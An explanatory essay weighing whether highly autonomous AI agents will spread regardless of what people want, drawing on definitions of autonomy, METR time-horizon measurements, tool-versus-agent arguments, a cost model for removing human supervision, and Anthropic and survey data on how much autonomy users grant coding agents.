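# Will highly autonomous AI agents be built even if nobody really wants them?

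## What does it mean to say that nobody wants highly autonomous AI agents?

AI agents are computer systems that pursue a goal by using tools such as a web browser, a mailbox or a programming environment. Most current agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Much of the debate about their future concerns what engineers will be able to build. Some people argue instead that agents able to run for long periods without human direction will stay rare because few people want them, even though engineers can already build them or soon will. Others reply that competition will bring these agents into use whatever people prefer. The two sides often use the same words for different things, so those words need to be defined before evidence can count for or against either side.

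### Agents, autonomy and generality

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, found companies using the word "agent" for everything from a system that answers a single prompt to one that handles a customer's complaint over many steps. They define an agent as software that can create "context-specific plans in non-deterministic environments", meaning that it plans for the situation at hand when the outcome of an action is uncertain. For a question about demand, it is enough to define an AI agent as an AI system that uses tools to take actions towards a goal, not only to answer questions.

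Autonomy is how much an agent decides and does without a human directing or approving each step. Generality is the range of domains and kinds of task it can handle. A system can have a lot of one and little of the other. A driverless taxi is highly autonomous but does only one job, while a chatbot may discuss any subject but do nothing outside the conversation. A highly autonomous general agent has both, so it can pursue broad goals over long periods, in many domains, with little or no human approval. For example, an agent told to run a company's purchasing might spend months choosing suppliers, negotiating, signing contracts and making payments while a manager only glances at the quarterly totals.

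Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face sort systems into five levels by how much the model controls what the program does. The table follows their levels and adds an example of each from a shop's customer mailbox.

| Level | What the model controls | What people control | In the shop's mailbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing in the program's course | Everything | The program prints the model's summary of each email |
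| Router | Which of two paths the program takes | How each path works | The model sends an email to refunds or to repairs |
| Tool call | Which tool runs, and with what inputs | What the tools do | The model picks the order database and fills in the order number |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, when, how, and whether to go on | Which functions exist | The model finds the order, checks stock, offers a replacement and continues until the case closes |
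| Fully autonomous agent | The whole course, including new code | Nothing once it runs | The model writes and runs a program to reach a courier's system that nobody at the shop had connected |

Mitchell and colleagues conclude that risks to people grow as users give agents more control, and they find no clear benefit of full autonomy. They argue that developers should not build fully autonomous agents and should prefer semi-autonomous ones, over which people keep some control.

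The scale is useful, but it grades how much control the AI has over a program, and a buyer may care instead about how much say they keep over what the agent does. A coding agent that writes and runs a script in a sealed test environment, then waits for a programmer to accept the result, has the defining feature of the top level, even though its user still approves everything that matters. An agent with a fixed set of functions and permission to move money for a month sits one level lower, but its owner has far less say.

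*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) defines full autonomy differently, using a three-level scale from 1990. A system at the first level achieves objectives that people set, one at the second adapts to changes in its environment, and one at the third develops its own objectives. The paper calls a system fully autonomous if it is at the third level and has no responsible human oversight. It is hard to think of anyone who would buy software that chooses its own aims, so on this definition "nobody wants it" is probably close to true but not very informative. The unresolved dispute is about demand for software that is given an aim and then needs no further attention, and it is easy to imagine a customer for that.

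### Who is "nobody", and what counts as wanting?

"Nobody" could refer to at least six groups. End users are the people whose mail or bank account an agent would handle. Firms also buy agents, and a firm may want one that its staff would oppose. Developers decide what to build, and investors can fund a product for years before it has many customers. States may want agents for defence or administration. The last group is the public, most of whom would be affected by agents they had not bought.

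OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says the company aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company reports that it already has an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI specifies human supervision for the future system as well, and people there still set research priorities, so this falls short of a general agent that acts without approval. Even so, at least one developer with the means to make agents more autonomous plainly wants to, which makes the literal claim that "nobody" wants them hard to defend.

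"Wants" is also ambiguous. Private demand is what a person or firm would choose, taking what everyone else does as given. Collective preference is what the same people would choose for everyone at once. At a concert with seats, once the front rows stand up, the people behind them have to stand to see. Each person chooses to stand, though nearly all would prefer that everyone sat down. An observer who counted the people standing would learn the private demand for standing, but could easily conclude, wrongly, that most people preferred a standing crowd.

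### Three readings of the claim

Given these distinctions, the claim that nobody wants highly autonomous agents could mean three things, each of which could be false for a different reason.

The no-buyers reading is that no person or firm would buy such an agent even if it worked. This is the boldest version, and it assumes that an agent acting alone is worth little more than a tool with a human in charge. Customers could refute it by paying full price, renewing after the trial period, and letting the agent work without approval even though a supervised version was on sale. Free trials and pilot projects would be weak evidence, since a firm may run a pilot out of curiosity. Sales of agents that people supervise closely would not count, so figures on how much autonomy users and companies grant matter more than revenue.

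On the reluctant-buyers reading, people buy these agents but wish that no one had them. In a Gulf Times commentary, Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, describes how this could happen. He contrasts AI that advises a human decision-maker with AI that acts in the human's place, and imagines a company whose buying agent has been trained never to give ground on price. A seller with no other customers may have to accept a very low offer, so the agent benefits its owner. If every company had such an agent, Acemoglu thinks the result "would not be any better", because each negotiation would become a game of chicken in which neither driver swerves, and some deals that would have benefited both sides would fail. He argues that people rarely bargain like this, partly to protect their reputations but more because most lack the nerve.

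His argument is a thought experiment without data. It also assumes that owners would train their agents to be uncompromising, but an owner who loses enough deals has a reason to train for flexibility. The reading it illustrates can still be tested. A researcher could ask owners how much money they would need to give up their agent if everyone else kept theirs, and how much if everyone gave theirs up. If owners demanded a substantial payment in both cases, they would be getting something they valued for its own sake, and the reading would be wrong about them. The reading would also be much weaker if firms that refused agents lost no business to firms that used them, because competition would not be pressuring firms to adopt agents.

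The claim could also mean that a few developers, investors or governments want highly autonomous agents but most people do not. Broad demand among ordinary users and firms would be evidence against this reading. So would a loss of interest among the few, for instance if the developers with the most money stopped funding such systems while they could still afford to. The number of people who want these agents is weak evidence of whether they will be built, because a small group with enough capital can build a product that most people never asked for.

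A poll in which most people reject autonomous agents would fit all three readings, so polls can't show which is correct. Strong sales would refute the no-buyers reading but not the reluctant-buyers one. If there are no buyers, highly autonomous agents will stay rare even without a law against them. If buyers are reluctant, the agents can spread widely among people who regret it, and only some form of joint action would stop them. A person can therefore agree that nobody wants these agents, in the sense of collective preference, and still expect them to become widespread.

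### Feasibility as a limit

If AI agents can't do the work, their absence isn't evidence of what people want. A few years ago, inability was the obvious explanation for their absence, but that explanation is now much weaker, at least for some kinds of work.

The usual yardstick comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. Agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the human time. In simplified form the curve is

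p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a human expert needs, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The horizon is a measure of difficulty. It does not give the hours an agent can run unattended, and agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

The horizon has grown quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put it at about five hours for the leading model in January 2026 and about twelve for that model's successor, released two and a half months after it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, gives METR's newest measurement, which uses longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026)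 reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The number is uncertain. Long tasks are expensive to try out on people, so most of the human times in the new set are estimates. Cotra's twelve hours already came with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The trend is more certain than any single point on it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's earlier analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems that difficulty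 for the AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Reliability is the bigger problem for someone deciding whether to leave an agent alone, because a 50% success rate is a poor reason to leave it unsupervised. In the formula above, an agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of length h divided by 4^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon when β equals 1. Ordinary work is also messier than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have success criteria that a computer can check. METR warns that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the work as a whole.

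Records from inside the AI companies also support this. OpenAI's agents finish 46% of the research tasks staff give them that would take a human two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Success rates vary widely between jobs. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports a 79% success rate for checks on training runs and a 75% failure rate for complex coding on inference, the running of finished models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80% success, horizons estimated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal puts those internal horizons at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine for Google. Naam derived the benchmark figures from a general index of capability instead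 of running METR's tests on the same models, so the exact multiples are uncertain, but the conversion alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Models are also weak at tasks that require judgment. When METR had models design new AI evaluations for its researchers, the staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal notes that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. METR has only a few tasks of this kind, so the pace of improvement is hard to predict.

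Demand for autonomy is hard to test while agents are unreliable. A firm that turns down an agent because it fails half its assignments may have no objection to autonomy, and may buy a more reliable version next year. Programming offers a better test, especially on tasks where a computer can check the result and agents already succeed most of the time. If users still approve every step of those tasks, a preference for staying in charge probably explains more of their caution than it does where agents often fail.

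## Is an agent that acts alone worth more than a tool with a human in charge?

Few people would buy highly autonomous agents if a good tool gave them nearly everything an agent could. A tool AI informs or advises while a human decides and acts. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was an early advocate of building advanced AI this way. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one, and the driver decides whether to follow it. On his account, tools and agents both first calculate which action would best serve a given aim. A tool then displays that action, whereas an agent takes it. Most software can stop after the calculation, so Karnofsky expected even very advanced AI to work as a tool by default. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern disagrees with him in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*.

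### The price of keeping a person in the loop

One of Gwern's arguments is that keeping a person involved limits how much AI can speed up a process. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, if the person accounts for a share h of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. If the person takes half the time, even an AI that does the rest instantly can only double the speed.

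Human approval also takes up a larger share of the total time as the AI gets faster. Suppose that software takes 50 minutes to prepare an order and a manager takes 10 minutes to approve it. Dropping the approval cuts an hour to 50 minutes, which many firms wouldn't bother to do. Once the software needs only five minutes, the same approval takes up two-thirds of the time, and dropping it makes the process three times as fast. Gwern adds that people who mostly watch lose their skills and can cause more errors than they catch, as happened in chess played by teams of humans and computers.

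How much a delay for human approval matters depends on how urgent the task is. In high-frequency trading, waiting for a person to approve a trade would mean losing it, but an order for office chairs can usually wait until the afternoon without causing problems.

Gwern's other argument is that agents learn better. A system that chooses which data to look at, how long to compute and what to try next gets more from the same effort. Suppose a learner has to find the boundary between two categories among a thousand positions on a line. It needs on the order of a thousand examples if they are chosen at random, but only about ten if it can pick each one to halve the remaining range. AlphaGo, the Go program, first learned to predict human players' moves, then rose from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself. Gwern also offers a short proof that the best agent is at least as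 good as the best tool, since an agent can always decline to act. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when to hold back, and whether it has is much of what buyers worry about.

The learning argument is more convincing about how to train a system than about what customers will let it do. AlphaGo chose its own moves in training, but a player could still use the trained system just for suggestions. Training may also produce agency that no buyer asked for, but that concerns supply, not demand. In a 2022 post on his blog, Bayesian Investor, Peter McCluskey argues similarly that a trading firm can finish all the learning and strategy, with people involved, before it deploys the system. The live program then only needs to react to patterns in numbers. He also objects to Gwern's remark that people want a "money pump", not good advice on stocks, because he doubts that an AI of roughly human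 ability could tell a pump that fails gracefully from one that collapses like Bernie Madoff's fund.

Gwern, who argues most strongly that agents have an advantage over tools, accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the risk of many systems failing at once could slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the economic pressure to remain.

### Which decisions would people keep?

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that the most ambitious kind of agent offers "no compelling value". People value AI for what it does, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and no single service needs every ability an AI could have. Developers need a general ability to build new services, but a collection of systems can supply that. Some systems would design and test AI products, and others would do the products' work. Drexler calls this comprehensive AI services, and it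 includes agents as one class of product among many, with stable and bounded tasks. A buyer could also test the parts separately and have competing systems check each other, which is harder with one large agent.

He uses the phrase narrowly, to mean a self-modifying agent with open-ended goals. He expects competition to favour direct AI control wherever speed is critical, as in missile guidance. But he expects people to keep making strategic decisions, which are less urgent, have higher stakes and often have unclear criteria. An AI that can make an excellent decision can also suggest several excellent options, and a hurried executive can pick one in seconds. Letting the AI choose as well would bring small gains and growing risks.

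Drexler's distinction between tactics and strategy is persuasive for a board deciding whether to enter a new market. It is less persuasive for decisions that are neither split-second nor strategic, because it doesn't account for how many of them there are. A company's purchasing department may choose among suppliers hundreds of times a month. Few of those choices are urgent or would interest the board, but reviewing all of them is a full-time job.

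McCluskey is largely sympathetic to Drexler, but thinks the weak point in his argument is how much attention supervision takes. He imagines founding a pizza company. With a few hundred employees he can still control every policy, but this takes most of his attention. With thousands he has to delegate, so he stops giving detailed instructions and tells staff how to balance taste against health. To build a business empire he would give up managing and invest in many companies, rewarding whichever ones promise the most profit. At each stage, because his attention is limited, he gives broader goals to a system he watches less closely.

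McCluskey expects the same temptation with AI. He forecasts that human-level services will arrive "anywhere from months to a decade" before general AI systems with broad goals. The analogy is imperfect because employees share a good deal of common sense with their employer, and the law gives them their own reasons to behave. An owner of AI systems could also use other AI systems to help supervise them, which a pizza magnate could not. McCluskey considers tools that help people follow what an AI is doing, but is unwilling to bet that these tools will keep human-controlled services competitive.

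Drexler thinks people will probably build general agents unless someone prevents it, partly because so many want to. He also thinks advanced services would make these agents easier to build. If his argument is correct, it removes the main practical reason to buy such agents, but leaves curiosity and ambition as reasons to build them.

### How much agency have buyers paid for?

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) asks how strongly a useful AI system needs to pursue a goal. Her spectrum has a thermostat at one end and, near the other, a system that would upgrade the house, fund research and build a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees. Buyers gain from goal-directedness because they can state an objective and leave the planning to the machine. But the more relentlessly a system pursues its objective, the more it harms a user who has described that objective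 slightly wrong. The most profitable design is therefore probably somewhere in the middle, where the system achieves much of what the user wants without side effects that outweigh the benefit.

Grace adds that this middle point probably involves more agency than is best for society, because some of the side effects fall on other people. Her evidence, which she acknowledges is thin, is that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways. The argument also depends on how well developers can make agents do what users mean. If they get better at it, side effects shrink and the profitable amount of agency rises.

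Grace also sketches a world in which the forces favouring agency are weak. In that world, demand is mostly for systems like GPT and DALL-E, which turn an input into text or an image without trying to bring anything about. Systems as agentic as humans are few and make up a small part of the economy. She offers this as an illustration, not a forecast, but it is specific enough to compare with the 2026 market.

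The market has moved away from tools with a human in charge. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) shows that most use of the company's Claude models a year earlier was conversation, and that sessions now increasingly consist of long-running agentic tasks. In the chat product or Cowork, another Anthropic product, the median conversation that produces a blog post takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, a coding agent that people also use for other work, the median session that produces one contains a single human prompt. The requests are similar, so the difference is mostly in how much people delegate. Some of the gap in autonomy between the products remains when they use the same model.

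Transforming inputs is still a large part of how people use Claude. The most common outputs in chat and Cowork are explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). In February 2026, 53% of conversations on Claude's chat site were collaborative, against 52% three months earlier, according to PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening*. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) shows that coding work was moving from the chat site to Claude Code over the same months, so the stability of that share is a little misleading.

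Two other figures are weaker evidence for agents than they seem. In September 2025 Anthropic classed 77% of business use through its programming interface as automated, but automation in this sense is different from autonomy. A program that sends ten thousand product descriptions to a model for translation may involve no human back-and-forth, yet the model is still only transforming text. The other figure comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. PPC Land's *Agents burn 5x more tokens than humans as Zapier traffic drops* reports that agents there use nearly five times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as human users do.

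Token counts are a poor measure of how many tasks agents do. SaaStr's *Agents just passed humans in token usage* says that one agentic task can use more tokens than a hundred chats. If the ratio were exactly a hundred, agents using five times as many tokens as humans would be doing one task for every twenty chats. Most of the agents' tokens are also cached prompts, which take less computation to process again. The growth in agentic use is harder to dismiss. The Decoder's *AI is becoming AI's biggest customer* (2026) reports that agentic use rose 14-fold while human use rose 2.8-fold. It dates that growth from February 2025, but PPC Land dates the same 14-fold rise from February 2026, so agentic use is growing at an uncertain speed.

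Grace's sketch therefore describes a large part of the market but not the fastest-growing part. Her underlying argument has held up better, because asking for a blog post in one prompt delegates a limited task, which is very different from giving a system a broad goal and leaving it alone for months.

The same evidence fits Drexler's expectation of agents with bounded tasks. It fits less well with his emphasis on separate, specialised components, since one general model now powers both a chat service and a coding agent. Séb Krier, in a post that appears in New Savanna's *AGI considered as a collection of complex "things"* (2025), still defends the economic core of Drexler's view, arguing that demand and cost will produce many specialised systems and models of different sizes. Gwern correctly predicted the move from tools towards agents. McCluskey's sequence, with services first and broad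 agency later, matches events so far, but its range of months to a decade is so wide that events up to 2026 could hardly contradict it.

### When does it pay to remove the human?

The four writers disagree partly because they have different tasks in mind. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) offers a better starting point. It treats demand for agents as derived, meaning that people want an agent only for what it gets done, such as compiling a price list for gas grills. A person uses an agent either to get a better decision than they would make alone, or to get a similar or even slightly worse one with much less effort.

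On this view, asking whether people want autonomy in general is a bit like asking whether they want forklifts. The answer depends on the job, and for any particular job an owner can compare two costs. With a human in charge, the owner pays for supervision and delay, and still bears some losses from the errors that get through. Without one, the owner saves the supervision and the delay but bears the losses from a higher failure rate. Acting alone is cheaper when

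s + d > b(p1 − p0)L

where s is the cost of supervising one task, d is the cost of the delay, p1 is the failure rate without a human, p0 is the failure rate with one, L is the loss from a failure, and b is the share of that loss that the owner bears. The left side is what the owner saves by removing the human, and the right side is the extra loss the owner should expect.

Suppose supervision costs $20 per task, delay costs nothing, and a human reduces the failure rate from 2% to 0.5%. The table shows three cases.

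| Loss per failure | Owner's share | Extra expected loss, everyone | Extra expected loss, owner | Cheaper for the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 100% | $7.50 | $7.50 | Agent acts alone |
| $5,000 | 100% | $75 | $75 | Human stays |
| $5,000 | 20% | $75 | $15 | Agent acts alone |

In the last case, removing the human saves the owner $20 and adds $15 to the owner's losses, so it is a sound business decision. But the extra losses to everyone, including the owner, total $75, which leaves them collectively $55 worse off per task. The $60 that the owner doesn't bear is an externality, a cost that falls on someone other than the person who decides. Grace had this effect in mind when she expected the market to produce too much agency.

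With these numbers, an owner who bears the whole loss should remove the human from any task where a failure costs less than about $1,333. An owner who bears only a fifth of the loss should do so up to about $6,667. Between those amounts, removing the human benefits the second owner but is a net loss for society. Better agents also raise the threshold. If the unsupervised agent's failure rate fell from 2% to 1% and nothing else changed, the threshold for an owner who bears the whole loss would triple to $4,000. If the human made results worse, as in late human-computer chess, the owner should remove the human however much a failure costs.

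The cost of delay, d, reflects Gwern's point about speed. Suppose that waiting for approval costs $60 on a task where a failure costs $5,000. Supervision and delay then cost $80 together, more than the $75 of extra losses, so even an owner who bears every loss would let the agent act alone.

Supervision can be partial. For example, a firm could let its purchasing agent place small orders on its own and send only the large ones to a manager, as many firms already do with junior staff. Shahidi and colleagues regard this as a central design problem, because an agent has to learn when to act and when to defer to its owner. A fixed spending limit is easy to enforce, but the price of an order is a poor guide to how much harm a mistake would do, since a mistake with a $30 part can stop a production line.

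They also expect people to adopt agents more readily where preferences are simple. Someone selling a house mostly cares about price and speed, so an agent needs to understand only that trade-off. A buyer may care about the commute, the schools, the layout, the neighbourhood and many other things, some of which are hard to put into words. In the rule, p1 is higher for the buyer because an agent can handle the purchase competently and still choose the wrong house.

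The paper predicts that agents will first gain ground where people already pay human intermediaries, such as property and job search. Stakes are high in those markets, so the break-even rule suggests limiting the agent to searching and screening, while a person signs the contract. The paper also describes demand for tasks that nobody would otherwise have attempted, and the case for autonomy is stronger there. For example, an agent might watch dozens of shops for weeks to save $10 on a kettle. No one would pay $20 to supervise that, so the task gets done only if the agent acts alone.

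The rule compares averages, but a firm that one large failure would bankrupt may pay far more than $75 to avoid an average loss of $75. Limited liability can make a firm willing to pay less, because a company with $1 million in assets can cover at most 20% of a $5 million loss, however strict the law is. Failure rates are also hard to know in advance, especially for rare failures, and an owner who has seen a hundred tasks go well may underestimate a 2% risk.

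### What if checking costs more than the work?

In the example, checking costs $20 whatever the task, but in practice the cost varies enormously. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that this cost is now the binding limit on what agents can usefully do. The paper points out that the first widely adopted AI products were chat, images and short pieces of code, all of which a person can check in seconds.

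Their model gives each task a cost of automation and a cost of verification. Computing power steadily lowers the first. In simplified form, the second is

cost of checking = w × t / S

where w is the wage of the person who checks, t is how long it takes to find out whether the work was good, and S is the stock of relevant human experience. Doubling the wait for feedback doubles the cost of checking, and so does halving the available experience. Computing power doesn't appear in the formula, so as it grows, more and more tasks become cheap to automate but too expensive to check. Catalini and colleagues also expect experience to shrink, because agents take over the junior work through which people become experts.

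The paper derives its results from a theoretical model that makes assumptions about costs instead of measuring them. *On Economics of A(S)I Agents* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tries to estimate the costs. It assumes that an agent uses $17.60 of computing for each hour a human would need to do the task. It also assumes that a reviewer paid $150 an hour checks each attempt in a fifth of the time the task would take a human, which adds $30 per hour of human work. Checking then makes up 63% of the total cost, or 45% to 70% under other plausible assumptions.

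Failed attempts multiply the costs of both computing and checking. If an agent's 50% time horizon is five hours, the post estimates that a 40-hour task takes about 20 attempts and costs $37,000, against $6,000 for a person. With a 40-hour horizon, it takes two attempts and costs about $3,800, of which $2,400 is for checking. The post's base case was a five-hour horizon that doubled about every seven months. Horizons have since grown much faster, and the best models now reach about a working week on METR's tasks. The post's estimates of when long tasks would become affordable are therefore out of date, at least for work that resembles those tasks. For messier work, where companies' internal records imply far shorter horizons, the five-hour estimate may still be closer. Better agents don't change the share of the cost that goes to checking, because fewer attempts reduce both costs by the same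 proportion.

Automatic checks change this comparison. The post suggests that coding agents succeeded commercially before other kinds because a test suite can check code cheaply. Computers can check formal proofs cheaply too. Using a second AI model as the checker is more doubtful. Catalini and colleagues warn that two similar models share blind spots, so the second may approve the first one's mistakes and give the owner false confidence. A test suite doesn't have that weakness, but it only catches errors that someone thought to test for.

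Expensive checking can lead an owner to use an agent without human control. Take the $5,000 task again and suppose that the agent's work is worth $60 to the owner but checking it costs $80. Expected losses from failures are $25 per task with supervision and $100 without it. If the owner bears all of these losses, a supervised agent loses $45 per task on average and an unsupervised one loses $40, so the owner is better off using neither. If the owner bears only a fifth of them, the unsupervised agent earns $40 per task on average, while the supervised one still loses money. Catalini and colleagues conclude more generally that where checking is unaffordable and others bear much of the harm, deploying agents without checking them becomes "privately rational".

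## How much autonomy do users and companies grant AI agents today?

The break-even rule describes when an owner gains by letting an agent act alone. It is harder to find out how often owners do this, because most companies that run agents keep their records private. The most detailed public figures are in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which covers millions of interactions with the company's own models.

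Anthropic used sessions from Claude Code, its coding agent, to study how long agents run and how people supervise them, because it can follow each session from the first prompt to the last. To see what agents do elsewhere, it took a random sample of about a million tool calls from its public programming interface, or API, through which thousands of customers connect their own software to Claude. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message. The API data cover a much wider range of uses, but Anthropic can't reliably tell which calls belong to the same piece of work.

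### How long do coding agents work alone?

Anthropic measured the length of Claude's turns, meaning how long it works before finishing, asking a question or being interrupted by the user. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, and over several months it stayed between 40 and 55 seconds. Only the longest turns changed much. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

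Turns can be short for reasons other than a user's caution. Renaming a variable takes a few seconds however much the user trusts the agent, and a faster model shortens turns without reducing its autonomy. Claude Code was also gaining users quickly, and newcomers give it less freedom, so the median turn length could stay flat even if experienced users were giving it more autonomy.

The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests this happened because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. Latent Space, an AI engineering newsletter, describes a rebound when Anthropic released its Opus 4.6 model. The longest turns grew overall, but three months of growth followed by a dip is a poor basis for a forecast.

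### How do people supervise them?

At the time of the study, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. Users who approve every action have little reason to interrupt, but those who let the agent run have to step in when it goes wrong. Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving actions to monitoring them, though it acknowledges that they may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

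The increase in auto-approval may partly reflect who kept using the product. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out had averaged about five a day. People who dislike delegating to software probably don't become such heavy users.

On Anthropic's API, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, like sending an email to a customer. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic's staff found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the company treats the human-involvement figures as upper bounds. But the figures may miss reviews that customers do later, in systems Anthropic can't see.

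People were less involved in harder tasks. A human appeared to take part in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of calls on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. This drop is to be expected, since approving each step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of steps.

Some limits on autonomy come from the agent itself. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of the cases where it stopped itself, it was offering a choice between approaches. Anthropic trains Claude to ask such questions, so measured autonomy depends on the developer's choices as well as the user's.

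Software engineering accounted for nearly half of API tool calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Counting calls exaggerates coding's share, because one programming task can involve many file edits. Even so, the detailed evidence on how people supervise agents comes almost entirely from programmers and others who write code.

### What changed later in 2026?

*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic's follow-up in June, covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It estimates that users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. It doesn't report turn lengths, so it can't show whether the longest turns kept getting longer.

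A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to around ten actions on average. People who knew the subject well got about 12 actions from each prompt, compared with five for novices. Their detailed instructions probably let the agent do more before it needed help, so in these cases more autonomy did not mean less human direction.

Both studies' Claude Code figures cover only interactive sessions. They exclude runs that a program starts with nobody at the keyboard, which Anthropic says make up a substantial share of activity. Those runs may be the most autonomous, so the figures probably understate how much people delegate.

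In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In this mode, an automated check, rather than the user, reviews each action and blocks risky ones. Users had been approving 97% of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions already started with permission checks bypassed. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps on those plans.

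The new default makes later usage figures harder to interpret. People often keep a product's default settings, so an agent may now run without human approval only because nobody changed the setting. The earlier 40% is better evidence of private demand, because those users had to switch from the supervised default to auto-approval.

The choice to turn off approval is evidence against the strongest form of the claim that nobody would buy autonomy, at least for programming. It is much weaker evidence of demand for highly autonomous general agents, because a user who turns off approval for a job that takes a few minutes has not asked for an agent that pursues a broad goal for months.

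### Could agents already handle more?

Anthropic infers from the February data that there is a "significant deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle significantly more autonomy than people give them in practice.

The longest turns grew steadily. If ability were the only limit, they should have jumped with each new model. But users don't all discover on the first day what a new model can do, so even an increase caused entirely by better models might be spread over weeks and look smooth.

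Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This shows that people can step in less and still get better results. But the same would happen if users were already giving the agent as much autonomy as it could handle, and intervened less as it improved.

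Anthropic also compares its data with METR's tests. METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take humans nearly five hours. At the time of the comparison, the 99.9th percentile turn in Anthropic's data lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two numbers are not directly comparable, since METR's is based on how long a human would take and Anthropic's on how long the agent runs.

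The difference in units could explain the whole gap for the longest turns. If the agent worked about seven times as fast as a person, a 42-minute turn could contain a five-hour task, and the most ambitious users would already be at METR's limit. At that speed, the median turn would contain only about five minutes of human work. That is far below what the model could do, but many of those turns were probably short because the request was small.

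A 50% success rate is also a generous threshold for saying that a model can handle a task. With an 80% threshold, the five hours would fall to about an hour and a quarter on the simplified curve with β equal to 1.

There is therefore probably an overhang, but it is hard to measure, and all of this evidence comes from one provider. The overhang has probably grown since, because people's habits have probably changed more slowly than the time horizons METR measures.

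### What do people say they would allow?

Usage data leaves out everyone who has never tried an agent. Surveys can reach those people, but many survey sponsors sell products or services related to the questions they ask.

*Australians wary of personal AI agents, survey finds* (Laguilles, 2026) reports that Conjointly, a market research firm in Sydney, questioned 1,442 Australian adults in October for its own regular survey. Of these, 26% would consider using a personal AI agent, 51% would not, and 23% were unsure. Conjointly also asked which of ten tasks people would let an agent do without checking first. Half chose none. A quarter would let it add items to a shopping list, 19% would let it negotiate a lower bill, 17% manage a calendar, 8% book flights or holidays, and 7% make a purchase.

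Among people under 30, 38% would consider an agent, compared with 12% of those over 55. Americans were somewhat more willing overall. Of 1,385 American adults who answered the same questions, 32% would consider an agent and 40% would not trust one with any of the tasks.

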